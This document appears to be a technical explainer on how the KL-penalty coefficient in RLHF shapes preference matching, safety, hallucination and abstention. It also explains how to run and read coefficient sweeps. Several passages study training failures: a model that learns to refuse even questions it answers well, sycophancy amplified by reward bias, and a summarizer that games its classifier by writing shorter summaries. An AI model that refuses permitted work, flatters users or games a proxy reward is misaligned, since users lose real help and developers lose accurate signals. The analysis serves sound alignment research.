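When a question has no single right answer, a developer may want a model to give each answer about as often as people prefer it. If 60% of people prefer tea and 40% prefer coffee, the model would recommend tea about 60% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference matching in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They prove that the KL-penalized objective does not in general produce it, even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

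Their argument treats differences in reward as log odds of human preference, as InstructGPT did. For two answers A and B, the odds that the optimal policy chooses A are

(reference model's odds of A) · (human odds of A)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the policy's odds between two answers equal the reference model's odds times the human odds, so they match the human split only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. With any other β, equal reference probabilities don't ensure a match, because the formula raises the human odds to a power other than 1.

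Suppose the reference model favors A by 80 to 20 and people favor B by 60 to 40. The reference odds of A are 4 and the human odds are 2/3. With β = 1, the product is 2.67 and the policy produces A about 73% of the time, so it still mainly reflects the reference model even though most people prefer B. With β = 0.1, the human odds become (2/3)^10 = 0.017, the product is 0.069, and the policy produces A only 6.5% of the time. Loosening the penalty this far removes the inherited bias but overshoots the human split, in which 40% of people prefer A.

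The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for a reference model that leans the other way, toward B:

| β | Share of A if the reference model gives A 80% | Share of A if it gives A 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.7% | 18.7% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 34.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.5% | 0.4% |

The target in both columns is 40%. In the first column, β = 0.23 comes close, but the right coefficient differs from question to question. If the reference model favored A by only 60 to 40, β = 0.5 would match the target. A coefficient sweep cannot fix the kind of bias in the second column, because the reference model already favors the majority answer more than people do, and every positive β pushes further in that direction.

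Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case where the policy virtually disregards a minority view. It can happen if the reference model gives one of the answers zero probability, because the policy then can't produce that answer at any value of the KL coefficient β. It can also happen if β is very small, because the policy then follows the majority almost every time. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives two answers equal probability, the policy chooses an answer preferred by 70% of people more than 99% of the time. Without any penalty, it chooses an answer preferred by 51% of people 100% of the time.

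A small coefficient amplifies errors in the reward in the same way. Suppose a reward model overrates flattering answers by 0.2, and the reference model flatters 10% of the time. The optimal policy flatters 12% of the time with β = 1 and 45% of the time with β = 0.1. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarizes a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues of how this amplification produces sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Bias in the raters' choices creates a reward gap in favor of agreement, and optimization then amplifies the bias. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the others.

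### Matching regularization

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the optimal policy reproduce the human split exactly. For a single prompt, let π be the probability of a response and R(π) the term that the objective adds to its reward. Maximizing the average of r + R(π) requires that r + R(π) + πR′(π) be the same for every response. Preference matching requires that r equal ln π plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

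R(π) + πR′(π) = −ln π + constant

Its solutions are R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π. The two constants do not affect which policy is best, which leaves −ln π, whose average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The matching objective therefore maximizes reward plus entropy, with no coefficient to tune and no reference model whose bias the policy could inherit. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. Under the same assumptions, Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL divergence with another member of the f-divergence family does not remove the bias.

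The reference model also kept the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, with the entropy term alone, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. A value in the thousands indicates gibberish. They suggest that the cause is the huge number of meaningless strings, to which the reward model still assigns scores. To fix this, they propose a mixed penalty that uses the entropy term where the reference model's probability is at least some threshold α and the ordinary log-ratio elsewhere. They prove that the optimal policy then matches preferences among the responses that meet the threshold.

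They compared the two methods by sampling two responses to each test prompt. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the split implied by the trained model's probabilities and the split implied by the reward model. Zero would be a perfect match. The middle column gives the best result among thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5:

| Model and β | Mismatch with the KL penalty | Lowest mismatch with the mixed penalty |
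|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The mixed penalty gave a closer match in every case. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of β. With the ordinary penalty, the mismatch grew with β for Llama-2-7B but hardly changed for OPT-1.3B. The target split was also computed from rewards divided by β, so each row measures the distance to a different target. The target is far more one-sided at β = 0.1 than at β = 1, and the measure cannot detect the kind of overshoot in the tea-and-coffee example.

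Comparing the probabilities of individual responses is also a poor way to measure a bias between opinions. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model usually gave one response in a pair nearly all of the pair's combined probability, likely because of differences in length. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a long response is almost always much less probable than a short one. A model could recommend tea and coffee equally often and still give a short recommendation of tea a million times the probability of a long recommendation of coffee. A developer checking for bias should add up the probability of all responses that express each opinion, which in practice means sampling many responses and counting how many express each one.

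### Safety results at different coefficients

The odds rule, the KL results and the formula for two answers are theorems about the optimal policy. Trained models may never reach that optimum, and few published experiments measure safety at several values of β.

The clearest such measurements come from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*. They trained models with GRPO on prompts from a safety dataset, using an unusual reward: the more confident the model was in its choice of each token, the higher the score. They had noticed that models refuse harmful requests more confidently than they comply with them, so rewarding confidence mostly rewards refusal. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests, disguised by 20 jailbreak methods, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety training. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted 84.3% of the attacks.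 The last column is calculated from the other figures:

| β | Attacks resisted | Attacks that succeeded | Odds of success relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.37 |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.093 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.049 |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.016 |

The strongest penalty left about seven times as many successful attacks as β = 0.001, the penalty Shen and colleagues used in their main experiments. But at the weakest penalty, β = 0.0001, scores fell by 5.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and by 3.7 points on the coding test HumanEval.

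The factor in the last column falls as β falls, as the odds rule predicts, but not by the predicted amounts. Halving β should square the factor, and 0.37 squared is 0.14, fairly close to the measured 0.093. Cutting β tenfold should raise the factor to the tenth power, which would leave almost no successful attacks, but the measured factor is 0.049. The coefficients are also tiny compared with GRPO's normalized rewards, so the optimal policy should be nearly free of low-reward responses at all four values. Training lasted only 30 steps, so the larger penalty probably slowed improvement more than it limited what longer training would have reached. The reward also measured confidence instead of safety, and the attacks differed from the training prompts.

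DPO results are less regular. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small safety add-on trained with DPO that reduced toxicity more as β rose, the opposite of what the odds rule predicts. Toxicity fell from about 0.24 at β = 0.1 to about 0.12 at β = 0.3, with little further improvement at 0.7, but the text became less fluent as β rose. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), confident errors also fell slightly as β rose.

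In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) varied β in DPO on Llama-3.1 and found that it did not predictably limit how far the model moved from the reference model. At β = 0.01, response quality collapsed, which made the safety score meaningless because a model that writes nonsense cannot give harmful help. They also tested a new method that separately penalizes moving away from the reference model on each response in the training pairs. With that method, a larger β did keep the model closer to the reference.

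The DPO loss helps explain the irregular results. If one response in a pair is always preferred in the data, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, whatever the value of β. How far the policy moves from the reference model then depends heavily on when training stops. The loss also constrains the policy only on responses in the dataset, so the probabilities of other responses can change freely.

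For the same reason, good training metrics do not show that a fault is gone. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 harmful requests it had not seen in training. The metrics compare the probabilities of two fixed responses. If a refusal starts at a probability of one in a billion, training can make it a thousand times more likely and the model will still almost never write it. The paper attributes the failure to the model's strong initial tendency to comply and the small dataset. The experiments did not vary β, so they do not show whether the penalty contributed.

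Online reinforcement learning has a different problem with rare faults. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy happens to produce it, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. A group of eight responses contains at least one fault 57% of the time when the fault rate is 10%, but less than 1% of the time when the rate is 0.1%.

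They demonstrated this with a very small model, DistilGPT2, completing a single prompt with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, even without a KL penalty. Training a second model to find low-reward responses, and the main model to avoid them, brought the probability much lower at almost the same average reward.

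Zhao and colleagues also trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters with a KL penalty, using coefficients (written as 1/β in their paper) of 0.2 and 2. Rewards in that experiment ranged from about −10 to 10, so a coefficient of 2 was less severe than it sounds. For a reward gap of 10, it gives an odds factor of about 0.007, the same as a coefficient of 0.2 gives for a gap of 1. In both experiments, the settings that produced the fewest bad responses had a lower average reward after subtracting the penalty. The theory predicts such a trade-off near the optimum, since a policy with fewer bad responses than the tilt must score lower on the penalized objective.

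## How a strong penalty limits the reduction of hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or unsupported as fact. Training can correct this by teaching the model to give the right answer, leave out the doubtful detail, or abstain by answering "I don't know". If the model doesn't know the answer to a short factual question, abstaining is the only correction available. Many reference models rarely abstain, and the KL penalty most strongly discourages behavior that the reference model rarely shows.

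In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions or abstain when uncertain, and it rarely abstained. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, it gave wrong answers 55.3% of the time and abstained 6.0% of the time. On biomedical questions, it was wrong 43.9% of the time and abstained 0.3% of the time.

### How much abstention a coefficient allows

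Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze a model that first decides whether to answer and then writes its answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and abstention earns 0. (They write λ for c.) If the model's answer is correct with probability q, answering earns on average

m = q − c(1 − q)

Answering is worthwhile when m is positive, which requires q to exceed c/(1 + c). When c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1, this threshold is 50%.

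Let v be the log odds that the model answers, so that it answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function. Let v₀ be the reference model's log odds of answering the same question. If training can adjust v separately for each question, it settles at

v* = v₀ + m/β

This is the exponential tilt applied to the decision to answer, with the odds multiplied by exp(m/β).

Suppose the reference model answers 88% of the time, so v₀ = ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99. Its answers are right 30% of the time and a wrong answer scores −1, so m = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the model should abstain. With β = 0.5, v* is 1.99 − 0.8 = 1.19, and the model still answers 77% of the time. With β = 0.05, v* is 1.99 − 8 = −6.01, and it answers about 0.2% of the time.

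| β | Questions answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 88% | 62% |
| 1 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model switches from mostly answering to mostly abstaining when β falls below 0.4/1.99, or about 0.2. If β is above 0.5, the model still answers more than half the time even when its answer is always wrong, because m cannot fall below −1. Smaller coefficients still cause errors, but on questions closer to the threshold. With β = 0.3, the model mostly answers questions it has a 20% to 50% chance of getting right. With β = 0.1, that range narrows to 40% to 50%.

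The switch requires a smaller β when the reference model abstains less. The last column below applies the formula to the abstention rates that Gao, Huang and colleagues measured, again with m = −0.4:

| Model and questions | Wrong answers | Abstentions | β at which the model abstains half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 55.3% | 6.0% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 27.1% | 1.3% | 0.09 |
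| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ (biomedical) | 43.9% | 0.3% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 44.5% | 32.5% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 33.3% | 17.0% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ (biomedical) | 35.0% | 21.8% | 0.31 |

These values use the average abstention rate for every question, so they are too high for questions on which the model abstains less than average.

The formula also assumes that training changes whether the model answers but not what it answers. This fits questions that the model always answers the same way, where q is the share of those answers that are right. If the model's answers to a question vary and 30% of them are right, training can favor the right ones. The optimal policy at β = 0.5 would then be right about 91% of the time and wrong about 4% of the time. The same coefficient can therefore remove most errors about things the model partly knows while hardly affecting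 errors about things it doesn't know.

A smaller β helps only if the reward favors abstention over a wrong answer. Many training runs give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. With that reward, m = q, which is never negative, so loosening the penalty makes the model answer more often. When Gao, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, abstention on Natural Questions fell from 6.0% to zero. Wrong answers also fell, to 43.7%, because the model answered more questions correctly.

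Penalizing wrong answers more heavily also favors abstention. With c = 4.5, the example's m becomes −2.85 and the switch comes at β = 1.43. However, the model should then answer only when it is at least 82% sure. Under GRPO, the heavier penalty for wrong answers may also have no effect on questions the model always gets wrong. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer.

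### How a weak penalty can lead to refusing everything

A real language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training cannot adjust each decision independently. Che and colleagues show that under a weak penalty, such a model can end up refusing even the questions it answers well.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one fifth of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 30%, so with c = 1 the average m is again −0.4. If training could adjust the model's behavior on each question separately, then with β = 0.05 the model would answer nearly all the easy questions and almost none of the hard ones. But the parameters are shared, so the hard questions, which outnumber the easy ones, push the model toward abstaining on the easy ones too.

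Refusing every question can still score higher than answering as the reference model does, because the KL penalty for refusing is limited. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, a model that always refuses has a KL divergence from it of −ln(0.12), or 2.12 nats. The reference model loses 0.88 · 0.4 = 0.352 per question, so refusing everything scores higher whenever β is below 0.352/2.12, or about 0.17. Che and colleagues made the same calculation for a model fitted to public benchmark results. The critical β was 0.116 for a reference model that answers 88% of questions and 0.041 for one that answers 99.9%. They put typical RLHF coefficients between 0.001 and 0.05.

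The penalty also has less effect as the model approaches total refusal. The derivative with respect to v is σ′(v) · m for the expected reward and β · σ′(v) · (v − v₀) for the penalty, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is the slope of the logistic function. This shared factor is 0.106 when the model answers 88% of the time and 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time, so neither the reward for easy questions nor the penalty changes the model much once it has almost stopped answering. Meanwhile, the average training reward rises toward zero, the reward for answering nothing, which looks like improvement on the reward curve.

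In simulations with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.01, the reward followed nearly the same curve for every coefficient. By step 10,000, a model with β = 0.001 and c = 4.5 answered no questions when it had to commit to its more likely choice. The best policy would have answered up to 47% of them, depending on how well the model could tell easy questions from hard ones. When each question had its own parameter, the model answered the share it should have.

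The same collapse occurred in real language models. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on a mixture of 80% questions that it usually got wrong and 20% that it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin each response by choosing either an answer token or a refusal token. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 other questions of the easier kind fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

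In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions but with their KL penalty, the median probability of answering stayed at 1.000, so that reward signal had caused the collapse. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near total refusal for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, ending with a median probability of answering of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65.

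These runs don't show how large β would have had to be to prevent the collapse, because Che and colleagues did not vary it. They also built the training mixture so that answering everything would lower the score. They note that other researchers have used rewards of 1, 0 and −1 without runaway refusal, and suggest that in those cases answering everything may not have lowered the score.

Gao, Huang and colleagues observed a similar problem, which they call the abstention trap. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B began to abstain much more early in training, and its accuracy fell. Most of the groups of responses that taught the model about abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so GRPO kept reinforcing abstention. To fix this, they first mainly reward correct answers, then reward abstention only when no response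 in a group is correct. The resulting model abstained on 40.6% of Natural Questions and was wrong on 16.7%, and its share of correct answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and training scores both the answer and the accuracy of that confidence. After training, the developer withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. On the same mixture of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

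A strong penalty does less harm in this design. If the penalty is β/2 times the squared distance from the initial confidence, the optimal reported confidence keeps a fraction β/(2 + β) of the original error, which is 20% at β = 0.5 and 2.4% at β = 0.05. This β is not directly comparable with a KL coefficient, because the penalty applies to the reported number instead of a distribution over responses.

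### Hallucination measured at different penalties

The most direct evidence that a stronger penalty preserves hallucinations comes from summarization. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to summarize BBC news articles in one sentence. The dataset, XSum, uses each article's opening sentence as the example summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't mention. An earlier study found that the article supported only about 20% of these summaries. The reference model was trained on them, so it had learned to add unsupported details.

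The reward was the logarithm of the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the article supports the summary. Roit and colleagues gave this reward a weight of 1 − α and the KL penalty a weight of α. Dividing by 1 − α shows that this is the usual objective with β = α/(1 − α):

| α | Equivalent β | Supported, according to the classifier | Supported, according to people | Average length in tokens |
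|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

The human figures come from 100 articles, with three people judging each summary, and have a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points. People also found the summaries from the weaker penalty more concise and better at capturing the main points. The stronger penalty kept the wording closer to the dataset's example summaries. That matters little because most of those examples contain unsupported claims.

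The run with the stronger penalty also used a lower sampling temperature (0.3 instead of 1), which makes the model's responses less varied. When Roit and colleagues varied both settings in a further experiment, a smaller α and a higher temperature each increased the share of supported summaries. The penalty therefore accounts for only part of the difference in the table.

The results can still be compared with the odds rule, which multiplies the odds of a fault by exp(−Δ/β). Since 1/β is 4 with the stronger penalty and 9 with the weaker one, the weaker penalty should multiply the odds by the stronger penalty's factor raised to the power 9/4. According to the classifier, the odds of an unsupported summary fell to 0.36 of their original value with the stronger penalty. The rule therefore predicts 0.10 with the weaker one, which matches the measured value. For the human judgments, the prediction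 is 0.30 and the measured value is 0.29. Such close agreement must be partly luck, because of the difference in temperature and because the rule applies to individual prompts, not to averages over many articles.

Summarization is also an easier case than abstention. Roit and colleagues examined 60 changes during training that switched the classifier's verdict, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as a place or a cause, and in 13 it had replaced a specific claim with a more general one. The reference model already writes sentences like these, so the correction requires only a small move away from it.

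A stronger penalty also doesn't reliably prevent the opposite failure, in which the model exploits the classifier. With α = 0.2, the 220-million-parameter version of the model learned to satisfy the classifier by writing summaries about half as long as the dataset's examples. Summaries from the 770-million and 11-billion-parameter versions changed only slightly in length.

The most detailed results on question answering come from experiments with very weak penalties. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO. For each training prompt, they collected up to ten relevant web pages in advance. A program selected the passages most relevant to the model's response, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked the response against them. The reward was 1 if the response contradicted nothing in the passages and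 0 otherwise, so a response of "I don't know" earned 1.

They set β to 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the smaller one. In long responses, they measured the percentage of factual claims that were incorrect. In short question answering, they measured the percentage of questions with a wrong answer when the model could also abstain:

| Model | β | Long-form hallucination, before and after | Short-form hallucination, before and after |
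|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 61.9% → 37.5% | 60.6% → 27.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.003 | 66.2% → 37.7% | 68.7% → 41.9% |

Much of the short-form improvement came from abstention. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Judging from the published accuracy figures, it had abstained on about 8% and 1% before training. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

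The model had not lost knowledge. When Chen and colleagues required it to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before on both tests. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The average score on ten tests of general ability rose from 61.6 to 62.2.

Chen and colleagues also compared KL coefficients and found that too weak a penalty was harmful. At β = 0.001, the model learned to write short, uninformative responses, which contained fewer errors but did worse on AlpacaEval, a comparison of chat response quality. Increasing β to 0.003 prevented this. They don't name the model in their discussion, but it was probably the smaller one. The main Qwen3-8B run also used β = 0.001 but lost less than one point on AlpacaEval.

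The weak penalty does harm because of how the reward is set. Abstaining always earns 1, the most an answer can earn, so only the KL penalty favors an answer that might be wrong. For a question the model gets right 99% of the time, answering earns 0.01 less on average than abstaining. With β = 0.001, that difference multiplies the odds of answering by exp(−10), and GRPO's normalization strengthens the effect. The optimal policy would abstain on almost any question with some doubt about the answer. The trained model abstained far less, so it must have been well short of that optimum. Training usually lasted 2,000 steps, and Chen and colleagues stopped a run if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

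For the same reason, the errors that remained after training are not evidence of an overly strong penalty. Both 0.001 and 0.003 are far below the values at which the penalty would block abstention, according to Che and colleagues' formula.

The measurements therefore support the claim for unsupported details in summaries, at β of about 0.11 and 0.25, but they do not test it for abstention. Che and colleagues simulated only coefficients up to 0.01, and the comparison by Chen and colleagues concerns even smaller ones. The prediction that a model with β = 0.5 will keep answering 77% of the questions in the worked example rests only on the mathematics. The earlier DPO result on confident errors is slightly in the opposite direction.

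### When the reward also depends on the reference model's knowledge

A lower β does not necessarily free the policy from the reference model's mistakes, because a reward can also tie the policy to what the reference model knows. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called KLCF that does this deliberately. It aims to make a model state more of what it learned in its original training and fewer things it did not learn there.

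The method first samples eight responses to each question from the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning. A program divides the responses into individual claims and checks each claim against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist of facts that the base model can state correctly. Li and colleagues also train a small reward model on supported and refuted claims to score new claims during reinforcement learning without searching for evidence. The final reward combines coverage of the checklist, accuracy on the facts it lists, and the reward model's score for all claims in the response.

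KLCF raised the share of supported claims on the FActScore test from 46.8% to 61.2% when training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B. It also increased the share of relevant facts that the model mentioned on LongFact, which also tests long responses. When Li and colleagues used only the reward model's score, accuracy rose further on most tests, but the model mentioned far fewer relevant facts on LongWiki than it had before training. A reward for avoiding errors can therefore make long responses too cautious, much as a reward for abstention can make short ones too cautious.

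Li and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and that using the limits of that knowledge as a stand-in for the truth "could reinforce these mistakes". They try to reduce this risk by checking claims against Wikipedia before training the reward model. They also acknowledge that the method isn't meant to teach the model new facts.

The KL penalty does not check whether a claim is true, and reducing β lets training correct a false belief only if the reward penalizes it. Roit and colleagues found errors in their best summarizer that the reward did not detect. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, which was true but was not in the article. The classifier passed most small additions like this one, possibly because it had learned the same facts in training, so the reward did not train the model to remove them.

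## Running a coefficient sweep and reading it

A coefficient sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in β. The exponential tilt predicts how much proxy reward each β allows, but it describes a perfectly optimized policy, and the proxy reward may not match what the developer wants. A sweep shows what real training achieves and whether the model has improved according to an independent judge.

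In an early sweep, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained summarization models to different KL divergences from the reference model and had people judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first as the policy earned more reward, then got worse as it overfitted the reward model, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*.

### How to run the sweep

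1. Fix the reward scale. Any normalization constants should come from the reference model's responses and stay frozen. If the training code keeps re-estimating them, the effective penalty drifts during the run. With GRPO, the developer should record the groups' average standard deviation, which converts β into reward units.
2. Space the values of β by a roughly constant ratio, such as 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The optimal policy depends on 1/β, so equal steps waste runs at the strong end: going from 0.1 to 0.08 raises 1/β only from 10 to 12.5, while going from 0.04 to 0.02 raises it from 25 to 50. The gains predicted before training suggest where to start.
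3. Change nothing else. The runs should share the starting model, prompts, learning rate, batch size, sampling temperature and response length limit. Repeating one β with another random seed shows how much the scores vary by chance.
4. Train until the curves of reward and KL divergence flatten. A sweep of short runs mostly measures how fast each one improves, as in the 30-step runs of Shen and colleagues.
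5. Log the measured KL divergence and the proxy reward on prompts outside the training set. The reward should be the value before the code subtracts the penalty. After subtraction, it rises when β falls even if the responses stay the same.
6. Score saved checkpoints, not just the last one, with a gold reward and with tests of capability and safety. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, so the developer should choose a checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

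For the KL divergence in step 5, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, sampled four responses to each of 512 prompts. They averaged ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over whole responses, which gives nats per response.

Step 6 needs enough comparisons to tell the runs apart. If two models are equally good, the measured win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons and 1.6 points with 1,000.

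A short calculation can reveal that a run stopped too early. Suppose two runs have coefficients β₁ and β₂, with β₁ the larger, and finish with average rewards r₁ and r₂ and KL divergences K₁ and K₂. If each run found the best policy for its own coefficient, neither could improve its own objective by switching to the other's policy:

r₁ − β₁K₁ ≥ r₂ − β₁K₂

r₂ − β₂K₂ ≥ r₁ − β₂K₁

Rearranging these gives

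β₂ ≤ (r₂ − r₁)/(K₂ − K₁) ≤ β₁

The extra reward per extra nat must therefore lie between the two coefficients. If it is above β₁, the run with the stronger penalty has not reached its optimum, and if it is below β₂, the run with the weaker penalty has not. The test works for any model that both runs could have produced, but the reward and β must be in the same units, so a GRPO coefficient has to be converted first.

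### The signatures of under- and over-optimization

In an under-optimized sweep, each reduction in β raises the KL divergence, the proxy reward and the gold reward together, so the run with the smallest β is the best. The larger coefficients were too strong, but the right one may be below the tested range, where the gold reward might keep rising. The developer should keep reducing β by the same ratio until the gold reward levels off or falls.

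Over-optimization produces the same pattern in the training curves, with the KL divergence and the proxy reward rising as β falls, but the gold reward drops. A wide enough sweep often contains both patterns, with the best gold reward somewhere in the middle. If the gold reward levels off over several values of β, the largest of them is usually the best choice, since it gets the same improvement with the least change to the model's other behavior.

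If reducing β hardly changes the measured KL divergence, something other than the penalty is holding the policy back.

Ji and colleagues observed over-optimization while tuning a chatbot. Their method splits β into two factors, one that scales the reward and one that scales the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. They held the reward factor at 0.1 and reduced the other from 1 to 0.1, so the total β fell from 0.1 to 0.01. The policy's win rate kept rising when the reward model judged the comparisons, so the smallest coefficient would have looked best on that measure alone. When GPT-4 was the judge, the win rate began to fall once the second factor dropped below 0.5, a total β of 0.05.

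### Matching runs by measured KL

Two runs with the same KL coefficient β can end at very different KL divergences from the reference model if their rewards, algorithms or training lengths differ. Plotting the gold reward of every checkpoint against its measured KL divergence makes such runs comparable. If the curves for different coefficients coincide, as they did for Gao and colleagues, β only determines how far the policy moves along the shared curve. If one curve lies above another at the same divergence, something other than the divergence must explain the difference in reward.

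Ji and colleagues used this kind of plot to compare training methods on a task where the policy had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. They looked at which method earned the most reward at each KL divergence, since a method can always earn more by moving farther from the reference model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* instead describes tuning β separately for each method until all the models reached about the same divergence, then comparing them.

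The same paper reports a drawback of strong penalties that an ordinary sweep would miss. It introduces a training method meant to produce safe behavior that survives later fine-tuning on other tasks. Among the settings that preserved the model's helpfulness and the variety of its responses, a smaller β left the safety reward higher after such fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that a large β confines the policy to a small region around the reference model, where fewer robust solutions exist. This result is for that method's objective and may not hold for ordinary GRPO. Still, a developer who expects others to fine-tune the model can repeat the safety tests after a sample round of fine-tuning.

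### An under-optimized sweep with online DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report a sweep that shows clear signs of under-optimization. They used online DPO to train language models to write short stories. In online DPO, the policy keeps writing new pairs of responses during training, and a judge model picks the better one in each pair. Their standard setup used a policy and a judge of 4 billion parameters each. For this sweep, the judge gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning.

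The gold reward came from a judge with 32 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues trained it on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

The sweep covered β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The highest gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1, where the KL divergence was 0.061, to 1122 at β = 0.002, where it was 0.887. The proxy ratings rose as well. The 765-point difference in gold ratings corresponds to odds of about 82 to 1, so the gold judge would prefer the weakly penalized model's story about 99% of the time.

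The best run used the smallest β tested, 0.002, so the optimum may be lower. Raychev and colleagues therefore make no claim about values outside the tested range. Their main experiments, which compared different judges, used β = 0.02, ten times the best value in the sweep.

In the middle of the sweep, β = 0.02 did slightly better than β = 0.01, against the overall trend. This one reversal is weak evidence of a real difference between the two values. Each curve in the paper comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much results would vary between runs with the same β. The trend across the whole fiftyfold range is much larger than this reversal.

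The run with the strongest penalty, β = 0.1, may also have needed more training, since it reached its highest rating, about 378, at the last recorded step. The figure of 357 excludes that step because it has no matching KL measurement. Some of the gap between the runs could therefore reflect slower training instead of a lower maximum rating.

Readers should treat the KL figures with caution too. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed values, and some of these are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. The values show that the weakly penalized policy moved much farther, but not exactly how far. A developer running a new sweep should save the raw values.

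The gold judge itself is a larger concern. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote all of those stories, and it might be less accurate on stories by a heavily trained policy. It also supplied the labels that trained the smaller judges, so if it overrates some feature of a story, they probably learned to overrate it too. The policy could then raise both the proxy and gold rewards without writing better stories, and a sweep couldn't detect the shared error.

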